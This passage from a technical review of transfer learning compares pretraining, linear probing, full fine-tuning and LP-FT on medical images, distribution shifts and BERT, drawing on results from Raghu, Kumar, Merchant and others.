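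In another test, they replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones, from none to all, and averaged the test error over that range. Pretraining reduced it from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. Training longer from scratch increases the error in this case, because the network eventually memorizes the wrong labels. The faster start may partly explain the improvement, since the pretrained networks trained for 10 passes and the others for 100, and a network that learns the task quickly can stop before it has memorized many wrong labels.

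### Small gains on medical images

COCO shows the same kinds of everyday objects as ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues tested what pretraining adds on medical images, which look very different. Diagnosis in their tasks depends on small local changes in tissue. They used about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays, and trained two standard ImageNet architectures along with four small convolutional networks of their own, called CBR. They scored each network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one.

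| Network | Weights (millions) | Retina AUC, random start | Retina AUC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Pretraining added at most 0.3 points, and a network with a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-50 scored within a point of it. The small networks are much worse on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of performance on this task.

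Raghu and colleagues summarize the chest X-ray results in the same way, but these results are more mixed. For three of the five diseases, pretraining made little difference or slightly reduced the score. For edema (fluid in the lungs), it helped all five architectures, and the score of CBR-Tiny, a small network, rose from 84.9% to 89.8%, a large gain for a network of its size on a large dataset.

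With 5,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6% but CBR-LargeT only from 93.6% to 93.9%. Raghu and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit with scarce data comes from the size of the standard networks, which are too large to train well on so few photographs. The pretrained ResNet-50 was still the best of the networks they compared with that little data.

Model size also affects how to read the evidence for reuse. Raghu and colleagues compared layers before and after training with CCA, a similarity score. The lowest layers of ResNet-50 stayed close to their starting point even when it was random. A stable first layer is therefore weak evidence of reuse unless one also knows how far a random first layer would have moved. Pretrained layers stayed closer to their starting point than random ones, but the difference was clear only in the lowest two stages,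 where Raghu and colleagues locate the real reuse. Some of the reused features are very generic. Training was as fast with a first layer of stripe-shaped filters generated from a mathematical formula as with the pretrained first layer.

### Separating features from the scale of the weights

Pretrained weights differ from random ones in their arrangement, which makes them respond to particular patterns, and in their overall size, which suits further training. Their size affects how strongly signals pass through the layers and how much a training step changes each layer.

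Raghu and colleagues separated the effect of learned features from that of weight scale by using random weights rescaled to match each pretrained layer's mean and variance. For example, a three-by-three filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right responds to vertical edges. Its nine weights have mean 0 and variance 2/3. A filter made of nine random numbers with the same mean and variance does not detect vertical edges, but its outputs on patternless inputs have the same typical size.

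Training a network from each of the three starting points then separates the benefit of the pretrained weights' scale from that of their arrangement. Any advantage of rescaled random weights over ordinary random weights comes from scale alone. Any further benefit from the pretrained weights must come from their arrangement, which includes the features. On both the retinal photographs and the X-rays, rescaling recovered much of the speedup, though it helped small networks less. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their exact values but destroys the filters, gave about the same speed.

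The scale of the weights also affected accuracy. With 10,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from rescaled ones and 94.8% from pretrained ones, so scale accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.5-point gain from pretraining. With 50,000 photographs, it accounts for half of a 0.4-point gain.

*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated this control on five medical datasets and four architectures, two of them Transformers. The table gives results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a plain vision Transformer. The measures differ between datasets, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

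| Dataset (pictures) | ResNet-50: random / rescaled / pretrained | DeiT-S: random / rescaled / pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Retinas (3,662) | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 |
| Skin lesions (about 25,300) | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 |
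| Lymph-node tissue (327,680) | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 |

On the two largest datasets, pretraining hardly helps ResNet-50, which is consistent with the findings of Raghu and colleagues. On the lymph-node images, nearly all of the small gain comes from the scale of the weights. On the three smaller datasets, the gains are larger and scale explains little of them. For skin lesions, rescaled random weights did worse than ordinary random ones, while pretrained weights raised the score by 0.131. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the 2019 study had examined an isolated case, in which the dataset was large and very different from ImageNet.

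The Transformer, DeiT-S, depends on pretrained features even with hundreds of thousands of images. A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. DeiT-S has to learn this from data, and the medical datasets seem too small for that.

The two studies still disagree about small sets of retinal photographs, where weight scale explained most of ResNet-50's gain in one study and almost none in the other. Training settings may be one reason, since Raghu and colleagues used fixed standard settings, while Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each type of starting weights and used a higher one for ordinary random weights. Badly scaled starting weights probably hurt training more when the learning rate isn't adjusted for them.

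### Larger pretraining sets and newer medical studies

ImageNet is also small by later standards. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021) used networks of up to 380 million weights and pretraining sets of up to 300 million pictures. Its largest network beat an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 by 1.2 points on mammograms, 1.2 on chest X-rays and 5.3 on skin conditions. On pictures from other hospitals or countries, the gains were 1.5, 1.9 and 6.3 points. The largest network matched the ResNet-50 with only 30% to 62% of the labelled data.

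These results show that more pretraining can help on medical images, including the chest X-ray collection that Raghu and colleagues used. They do not show how much pretraining contributes in total, because Mustafa and colleagues' baseline was a pretrained network rather than one trained from scratch. Part of the gain comes from the larger architecture. The larger pretraining set accounts for 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 points of the improvement on unfamiliar pictures.

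Since then, researchers have increasingly pretrained on medical scans themselves. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (Jiang and Veeraraghavan, 2026) compared nine methods of pretraining without labels on 10,412 CT scans. It tested how well the networks could then outline organs and tumours in CT and MRI scans, using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect overlap with the expert's outline. With 100 labelled CT scans of abdominal organs, a network trained from scratch scored 0.82 and the best pretrained one 0.87. The gap was wider with fewer labelled scans, at 0.66 against 0.79. More labelled scans narrowed the gap less for lung tumours, where the scores were still 0.66 and 0.73 with 350 scans. Pretrained networks also learned faster on every task, so the study found both a faster start and a lasting gain, depending on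 the target and the amount of data.

On a harder transfer, a related group found almost no lasting gain from pretraining. In *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar, Miranda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CT-pretrained Transformers on 169 MRI scans of rectal tumours. Networks trained from scratch made twice as many passes over the data. With one architecture, the median score for outlining the tumour accurately was 0.624 with pretraining and 0.618 without. With another, it was 0.621 with pretraining and 0.624 without. The dataset has very few patients, but each scan is a volume with a label at every point, which may explain why training from scratch worked about as well.

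Rangnekar and colleagues also measured how much of the pretrained representation survived. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two changes, artificial variation in the brightness of tumours and a shallower input with less empty padding. The version with both changes was the most accurate, and its deep layers had the lowest CKA similarity to the pretrained network, so more reuse need not mean better accuracy. Moving away from the pretrained features may not have caused the improvement, however, because the changed input could have affected accuracy and similarity separately. In Jiang and Veeraraghavan's experiments, when both the pretraining and target data were CT scans, the most accurate method also kept the most features. On MRI scans, all methods changed the features at every layer.

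### Text: pretraining without outside data

Whereas He and colleagues removed pretraining altogether, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), working with text in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, kept pretraining but removed the outside data. They pretrained a randomly initialized network on only the training texts of a target task, without the labels, then fine-tuned it on the same texts with the labels. Their main network was a small version of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learns to detect which words in a passage another network has replaced. For comparison, they fine-tuned a standard ELECTRA, pretrained on 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia.

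| Task | Size of target data | From scratch | Pretrained on target texts only | Pretrained on books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 27 MB | 91.75 | 94.34 | 93.72 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 65 MB | 65.49 | 78.39 | 82.29 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 139 MB | 50.00 | 97.53 | 97.30 |
| Linking words (Discovery) | 293 MB | 17.00 | 22.38 | 24.55 |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 461 MB | 61.94 | 65.26 | 64.55 |

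Pretraining on the target texts alone beat the standard pretrained network on seven of ten tasks, and on five of ten with RoBERTa, a larger network. On average, it improved on training from scratch by about as much as standard pretraining did, even though it added no information from outside the task. It gave only 77% of the standard improvement on MNLI, 71% on Discovery, and roughly 40% to 80% on tasks such as answering questions from a passage.

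These results do not straightforwardly extend the faster-start view to text. On PAWS, which has two possible answers, the network without pretraining did no better than guessing, so pretraining was essential there, but it did not require outside text. Krishna and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help because predicting words teaches a network more about language than the labels do, or simply because it leaves the weights at a scale that makes fine-tuning easier. Raghu and colleagues isolated the second effect with their rescaled random weights, and a similar control would help decide between the two explanations.

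Although the networks were equally accurate, the choice of pretraining data still influenced which examples they got right. Two networks' mistakes were less similar when they had different pretraining data than when they had the same kind of pretraining.

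## The case that full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Full fine-tuning usually beats linear probing on test data from the same source as the training data, which is what the comparisons so far have mostly used. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on pictures from other sources. Across ten such test sets, linear probing classified 66.2% of pictures correctly on average, and full fine-tuning 59.3%. Both methods start from the same pretrained features and only fine-tuning changes them, so the changes must have done some harm. Kumar and colleagues explain the harm with a mathematical model small enough to follow step by step.

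### Fine-tuning in a two-layer linear model

The model still has the form f(x) = v·g(x), but its features are linear, so g(x) = Bx. Here x is a list of d numbers, and B is a table of weights with k rows, one for each feature. The correct output for every input, familiar or not, is v\*·B\*x, where B\* holds the ideal features and v\* is the ideal head. Their product, w\*, gives the ideal weight on each input number. Pretraining has produced features B₀ that are close to B\*.

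The training inputs do not vary in every possible direction. Kumar and colleagues suggest typical sizes of 10,000 numbers per input, 100 features, and training inputs that span 5,000 dimensions. At these sizes, the training inputs span only half of the available dimensions, but unfamiliar inputs can vary in all of them.

Fine-tuning lowers the squared error on the training inputs. If X holds these inputs as rows, Y holds the correct outputs and r = XBᵀv − Y holds the current errors, the gradient for the features is

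∇L(B) = 2·v·rᵀ·X

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is also 0, and training never changes Bu, the features of u. For example, if one pixel has the value 0 in every training picture, the weights on that pixel keep their pretrained values throughout training, while the weights on other pixels change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

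The same head has to serve both the changed and the unchanged features. It also cannot move far without the features moving too. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the quantity

v·vᵀ − B·Bᵀ

stays constant throughout training. The gradient for the head is 2·B·Xᵀ·r, and working out the rates of change shows that v·vᵀ and B·Bᵀ always grow or shrink by the same amount. A head that starts at zero or at random values usually has a long way to go, so the features change a great deal along with it.

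### A worked example

Suppose there are two input numbers and one feature, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂, so w\* = (1, 1). The pretrained feature, 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂, is perfect because a head of 1.414 turns it into the correct output. The head starts at 0. In the training data x₂ is always 0, so the network learns only that (1, 0) should give 1. The unfamiliar test input is (0, 1), which should also give 1.

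Linear probing can only change the head, v. Fitting the training data requires v × 0.707 = 1, so v = 1.414. The prediction for (0, 1) is then 1.414 × 0.707 = 1.0, which is correct. The network gets x₂ right without any training examples of it because the pretrained feature already links x₂ to x₁.

Full fine-tuning can also change the feature's weights, b₁ and b₂. b₂ stays at 0.707 because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. Training keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and fitting the data requires v·b₁ = 1. Together these give v = 0.884 and b₁ = 1.132, so the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.884 × 0.707 = 0.625.

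| Method | Head v | Weight b₁ | Weight b₂ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.884 | 1.132 | 0.707 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| LP-FT | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly. In fine-tuning, the larger b₁ makes up for a head that is too small, but only for x₁. Stopping early would not help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.884 and the prediction for (0, 1) rises with it from 0 to 0.625, so every earlier prediction is further from the true value.

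LP-FT starts fine-tuning with the probed head of 1.414. The training error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove that the error in the example is no accident of the numbers. Their Theorem 3.3 gives a minimum for the error of full fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs, at every time t during training:

√L(t) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

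- L(t) is the average squared error on unfamiliar inputs.
- σ measures how much the unfamiliar inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If they missed some direction entirely, σ would be 0.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is 0 if some combination of features depends only on directions that the training data cover.
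- k is the number of features, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the ideal weight list.
- φ measures how wrong the starting head v₀ is. Its square is the absolute difference between (v₀·v\*)² and (v\*·v\*)².
- ε is the error in the pretrained features, meaning the distance between B₀ and B\* after the best possible rotation.

In the worked example with σ = 1, cos θ is 0.707, φ is 2 and ε is 0. The formula gives a minimum error of about 0.24, and the actual error is 0.375. The formula can also badly underestimate the error. A starting head of −1.414 has the right size but the wrong sign, which makes φ zero. The fine-tuned model would then predict −1 for (0, 1).

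Early stopping cannot remove the problem, because at every moment of training the network makes errors either in the training directions or in the directions missing from training. Suppose it did well in the missing directions. Its features there are still the pretrained ones, so its head would have to be close to v\*. But the head started far from v\*, and the constant quantity means that the features must have changed a lot as the head moved. They changed only in the training directions, where a head close to v\* would now give wrong answers.

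As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's error on unfamiliar inputs becomes negligible compared with the lowest error that fine-tuning reaches at any point in training. On familiar inputs, fine-tuning has the lower error because it can adjust the features until they fit the training data. Linear probing keeps the features fixed, so if they have some error, no head can fit the data exactly.

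The proof does not depend on why the training data miss some directions, and a very small training set misses many even when the test data come from the same source. This agrees with Kornblith, Shlens and Le's finding that linear probing does as well as or better than fine-tuning with only a few hundred training images.

Kumar and colleagues prove their result for LP-FT only in the example's setting, where the pretrained features are perfect and linear probing alone would be enough. They leave deep non-linear networks and classification as open problems, so the evidence for real networks comes from experiments.

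### Accuracy on ten distribution shifts

The experiments use six training sets and ten test sets from different sources. In Living-17, which covers 17 kinds of animal, the training pictures of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the unfamiliar test pictures show brown bears and polar bears. In DomainNet, the networks train on sketches and then classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. In FMoW, they train on satellite images of North America and then classify images of Africa and Europe. ImageNet has four test sets, including artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and photographs that other researchers had chosen because they were hard to classify (ImageNet-A).

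Kumar and colleagues used CLIP for ImageNet and DomainNet. For the other datasets, they used networks pretrained without labels, on satellite images for FMoW and on ImageNet for the rest. They chose learning rates and stopping points by accuracy on familiar data and used the unfamiliar images only for the final test.

On familiar pictures, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, linear probing 82.9% and LP-FT 85.7%. The results on unfamiliar pictures were as follows:

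| Training set → test set | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
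| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators followed the original datasets' collection methods as closely as they could.

"Damage" here is relative to linear probing. On Living-17, a network trained from scratch got 92.4% of familiar pictures and 58.2% of unfamiliar ones right. Fine-tuning from pretrained weights raised those scores by about 5 points and nearly 20 points, respectively. A comparison on familiar data alone, like most of those behind the faster-start view, would not show most of that benefit. The pretrained network did have an advantage, though, because Living-17 comes from ImageNet and pretraining had included unlabeled pictures of the unfamiliar animals.

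### Where the gap comes from

Three test sets account for most of the average gap of 7 points. Linear probing's total lead across all ten is 69 points, and about 60 of those come from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven, it leads by 1.2 points on average, or by 4 points without the two closely copied test sets. Under a large shift, fine-tuning therefore usually scored a few points lower than linear probing, and much lower on those three.

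DomainNet fits the theory least well of the three. Fine-tuning should do better than linear probing on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data, but here it also did worse on familiar sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 sketches was too small. The pretrained network was not the cause, since LP-FT reached 91.6% on the same sketches.

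Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, found an even larger failure when they fine-tuned the same kind of CLIP network on DomainNet. The network fitted the training sketches well and reached 76.1% accuracy on familiar sketches, but 45.2% on the other pictures. They suspect that it had learned shortcuts, simple cues that work on the training pictures but not on new ones. Networks tend to prefer such cues even when more complex ones are more reliable. This explanation doesn't require the mismatch between head and features that Kumar and colleagues describe, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

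The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A results are not independent of each other, because the results on all four ImageNet test sets come from the same fine-tuned network. The experiments also took a lot of compute, so Kumar and colleagues tried three learning rates and ran each only once. They did rule out one other cause, the random cropping and flipping of training pictures, which they had used for fine-tuning but not for linear probing. Fine-tuning without these changes was less accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

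All three large gaps involve CLIP. On Living-17, the gap was 4.4 points for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, 11.3 points for a ResNet-50 pretrained as part of CLIP, and 6.1 points for a larger CLIP Transformer. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million images with text, which cover many styles that ImageNet and DomainNet's sketches lack. A network pretrained on such varied data has more useful features that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can distort, which is consistent with the theory.

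Trivedi and colleagues also repeated the Living-17 and CIFAR-10 experiments. On Living-17, linear probing scored 9.6 points higher than fine-tuning on unfamiliar pictures. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored higher on both unfamiliar test sets, reaching 89.6% and 85.5%, while linear probing scored 81.9% on each. This reversed the 2.7-point lead that Kumar and colleagues found for linear probing on STL with the same architecture and pretraining method, so gaps of that size seem to depend on the details of training.

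### Early stopping

To test the prediction about early stopping, Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the unfamiliar test pictures to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning and the regularization strength for linear probing. This gave both methods an advantage that a developer would not have. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing, so most of the gap remained.

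The averages again depend on a few test sets. On DomainNet, fine-tuning still trailed by 20 points, but on STL the gap shrank to about half a point, and on FMoW fine-tuning moved ahead, with 40.2% against 37.1%. For some shifts, then, much of the loss came from training for too long or at the wrong learning rate. Andreassen and colleagues independently tracked accuracy during fine-tuning in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2022). According to Kumar and colleagues, they found that accuracy on familiar data keeps rising while accuracy on unfamiliar data levels off.

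### How far the features moved

Accuracy can show that fine-tuning did harm but not that distortion was the cause. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran the same pictures through each network before and after training and measured how far the features had moved. The table gives the average distance, multiplied by 100:

| Training set | Fine-tuning, familiar | Fine-tuning, unfamiliar | LP-FT, familiar | LP-FT, unfamiliar |
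|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar: STL) | 2.23 | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, features moved further for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, as the theory predicts. But the differences under fine-tuning are small. On Living-17, features moved 0.0188 for familiar animals and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, or 89% as far, whereas in the linear model features do not move at all outside the training directions. On FMoW, features moved further for unfamiliar pictures, yet linear probing still scored 4.6 points higher than fine-tuning.

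These figures do not refute the theory, because real unfamiliar pictures also vary in the training directions. A polar bear, for example, has much the same outline as a black bear. A convolutional network also applies the same filters to every picture, so changing a filter affects familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike. But the measurement is a weak test. If the features of all pictures moved by the same amount in the same direction, a single head could compensate. Distortion requires a head that fits one group of features and not the other, which cannot be determined only from how far the features moved.

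Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, tested the fit between heads and features more directly. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and fine-tuned seven copies on distorted digits, each after a different amount of linear probing. They then combined every head with every set of features, without further training. When a copy had started fine-tuning with a random or barely trained head, the other copies' heads did not fit its features. Among copies with more probing, the heads were nearly interchangeable. At least in this small network, starting from a poor head changes the features in a way that makes them incompatible with other heads.

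### When full fine-tuning does better

The theory predicts an advantage for linear probing only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small, fine-tuning was 92.3% accurate and linear probing 82.7%. That is a lead of 9.6 points for fine-tuning, compared with 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 itself.

To weaken the features, Kumar and colleagues replaced their pretrained network for Living-17 with one from an earlier method, MoCo-v1, whose accuracy on ImageNet was 10% lower. Fine-tuning and linear probing both became less accurate, but fine-tuning was now the better of the two on familiar animals (96% against 92%) and on unfamiliar ones (71% against 66%).

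Suppose that pretraining in the worked example had produced the feature 0.436x₁ + 0.900x₂, which gives x₂ too much weight. Linear probing would need a head of 2.29 to fit the training data and would predict 2.06 for (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1. Fine-tuning would end with a head of 0.95 and predict 0.86, because its small head happens to offset the feature's error. The theorem includes the "− ε" because of this kind of cancellation, which depends on the direction of the error. If the weights were swapped, to 0.900 and 0.436, linear probing would predict 0.48 and fine-tuning would do worse, predicting 0.36.

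A developer cannot easily check these conditions in advance. The features must be good enough for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, and the developer usually lacks labelled examples of the unfamiliar ones.

### Linear probing followed by fine-tuning

LP-FT aims to keep the benefits of both methods. Other researchers had already used it as a practical trick, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to try it for improving accuracy on unfamiliar data. It takes little extra computation, since training a head on fixed features is fast. On ImageNet, they gave each stage half as many passes over the data as ordinary fine-tuning, so the total number of passes was the same.

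On unfamiliar images, LP-FT came first on nine of the ten test sets and was within the margin of error of the best method on the tenth, Entity-30. Better accuracy on familiar data does not explain the gain. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, and the one trained with LP-FT reached 90.2% on STL, while the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.8%.

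The STL results also show that changing pretrained features can help. LP-FT beat linear probing there by 5.6 points, with feature changes about a thirtieth as large as those of ordinary fine-tuning. The changes may be so small partly because the probed head has larger weights, which turn a small change in a feature into a large change in the output. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) attributes the small changes to both these larger weights and the head's accuracy.

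On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT with three other ways of limiting distortion:

| Method | Familiar animals | Unfamiliar animals |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| Ten times higher learning rate for the head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Frozen network with a second, trainable network beside it | 95.5 | 81.0 |
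| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

Each of them recovered part of the loss. In the worked example, the higher learning rate helps because a head that learns ten times as fast as the feature accounts for more of the fit to the training data. The final prediction for (0, 1) is then 0.875 instead of 0.625.

Ren and colleagues question whether the head should finish training before the second stage begins. They split each change in the features into three factors: a slowly changing term that depends on the pretrained layers, a direction set by the head, and the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, which they call energy. With two classes, an untrained head might give each class a probability of 0.5, for a gap of 0.71. After probing, the correct class might have a probability of 0.95, for a gap of 0.07. The features would then initially change about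 a tenth as much.

A fully trained head can therefore leave too little energy for useful changes. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on STL, stopping the probing stage early gave better accuracy than completing or skipping it. They recommend full probing only when the pretrained features are nearly ideal for the new task. But they measured accuracy on familiar data, so a shorter probing stage may still reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. They also note that the gap never quite reaches zero in practice, so the features always change somewhat in the second stage.

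The fine-tuning stage of LP-FT needs care too. Trivedi and colleagues got acceptable results on DomainNet and Living-17 only when they froze the batch normalization layers and used very low learning rates, between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. CKA similarity to the pretrained network was then 0.92 on DomainNet and 0.99 on Living-17, so LP-FT had barely changed the features. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.79 for LP-FT and 0.68 for ordinary fine-tuning.

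Keeping the features close to the original did not improve every kind of robustness. When Trivedi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur and similar faults, ordinary fine-tuning classified 74.3% correctly, while LP-FT and linear probing each classified about 69% correctly. On DomainNet, fine-tuning did badly on unfamiliar pictures but was by far the most accurate method on adversarial examples, at 41.6% compared with 19.3% for LP-FT. LP-FT still ranked first when averaged over all their measures.

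All of these experiments use images. Kumar and colleagues note that linear probing works less well for text, so a probed head would be a worse starting point. They suggest replacing the first stage with prompt tuning, which trains a few added input vectors and keeps the network's weights fixed.

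## How much fine-tuning changes BERT, and how far the measurements can be trusted

Kumar and colleagues found evidence of distortion in image networks, but they measured how far features moved, not what information was lost. Studies of BERT from 2019 onwards examined which layers change during fine-tuning and what information about language survives. Most found mild changes, but they relied heavily on diagnostic probes and similarity scores, both of which can mislead.

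### Linguistic information before and after fine-tuning

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on three tasks:

- MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from the other
- SQuAD, more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, where the network marks the answer in the passage
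- dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective describes

They then froze each network and trained diagnostic probes to predict eight kinds of linguistic label from its activations. The scores are F1 values, which reach 100 when a probe finds every label and makes no mistakes. For comparison, they probed BERT's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context.

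| Information | Embedding layer only | Pretrained BERT | Change after MNLI | Change after SQuAD | Change after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.54 | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase types | 60.22 | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 79.88 | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Named entities | 89.63 | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 79.30 | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
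| Coreference (which words mean the same thing) | 89.90 | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Properties of participants | 78.05 | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relations between nouns | 58.82 | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Twenty-one of the 24 scores fell, two thirds of them by less than a point. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so many of these drops could be due to chance. The largest drop was 2.90 points, for semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD. Context had added 13.57 points to that score, so fine-tuning removed about a fifth of that gain. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for phrase types, which are closely related to parsing, and lowered most of the others.

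Merchant and colleagues also used a structural probe, which looks for the whole parse tree. It learns a matrix B such that, for the activations h of words i and j, the quantity

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

matches the number of steps between the two words in the tree. In "old dogs sleep", "old" is two steps from "sleep", because it depends on "dogs", which depends on "sleep". Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD lowered these scores slightly, mainly in the final layer. Fine-tuning on parsing raised them from layer 5 upwards.

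Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT catastrophically forget linguistic information. This surprised them because earlier studies had found that fine-tuned networks often ignore syntax and rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. They suggest that the information is still in the network but does not always influence its predictions.

### Which layers change

A probe measures only the property it is trained to predict. For a broader measure, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the pattern of similarities among the model's representations of different inputs before and after fine-tuning. Their inputs were 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences, and they averaged the results over three separately pretrained copies of BERT.

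The lowest layers hardly changed on any task. Fine-tuning on MNLI changed the model least, with a similarity to the original of 0.84 even at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5. Merchant and colleagues note that lower layers may change less partly because gradients tend to be weaker further from the loss. Raghu and colleagues had also seen lower layers stay stable when training began from random weights. Neither observation explains the differences between tasks.

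Further fine-tuning runs with BERT's lower layers frozen tested which changes the tasks required. Accuracy on MNLI dropped noticeably only when the last two layers were frozen too. SQuAD needed more than three trainable layers, and parsing performance dropped with the fewest layers frozen. The order of the tasks was the same as in the similarity scores.

Merchant and colleagues also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest, since freezing might work only because the upper pretrained layers already contain helpful features. Three layers were enough to come close to the full model's accuracy on MNLI, and five on SQuAD, so much of each task seems to need only shallow processing.

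The parsing result is harder to explain, because probes can recover much of the syntax from BERT without fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole tree takes more layers than labelling its parts.

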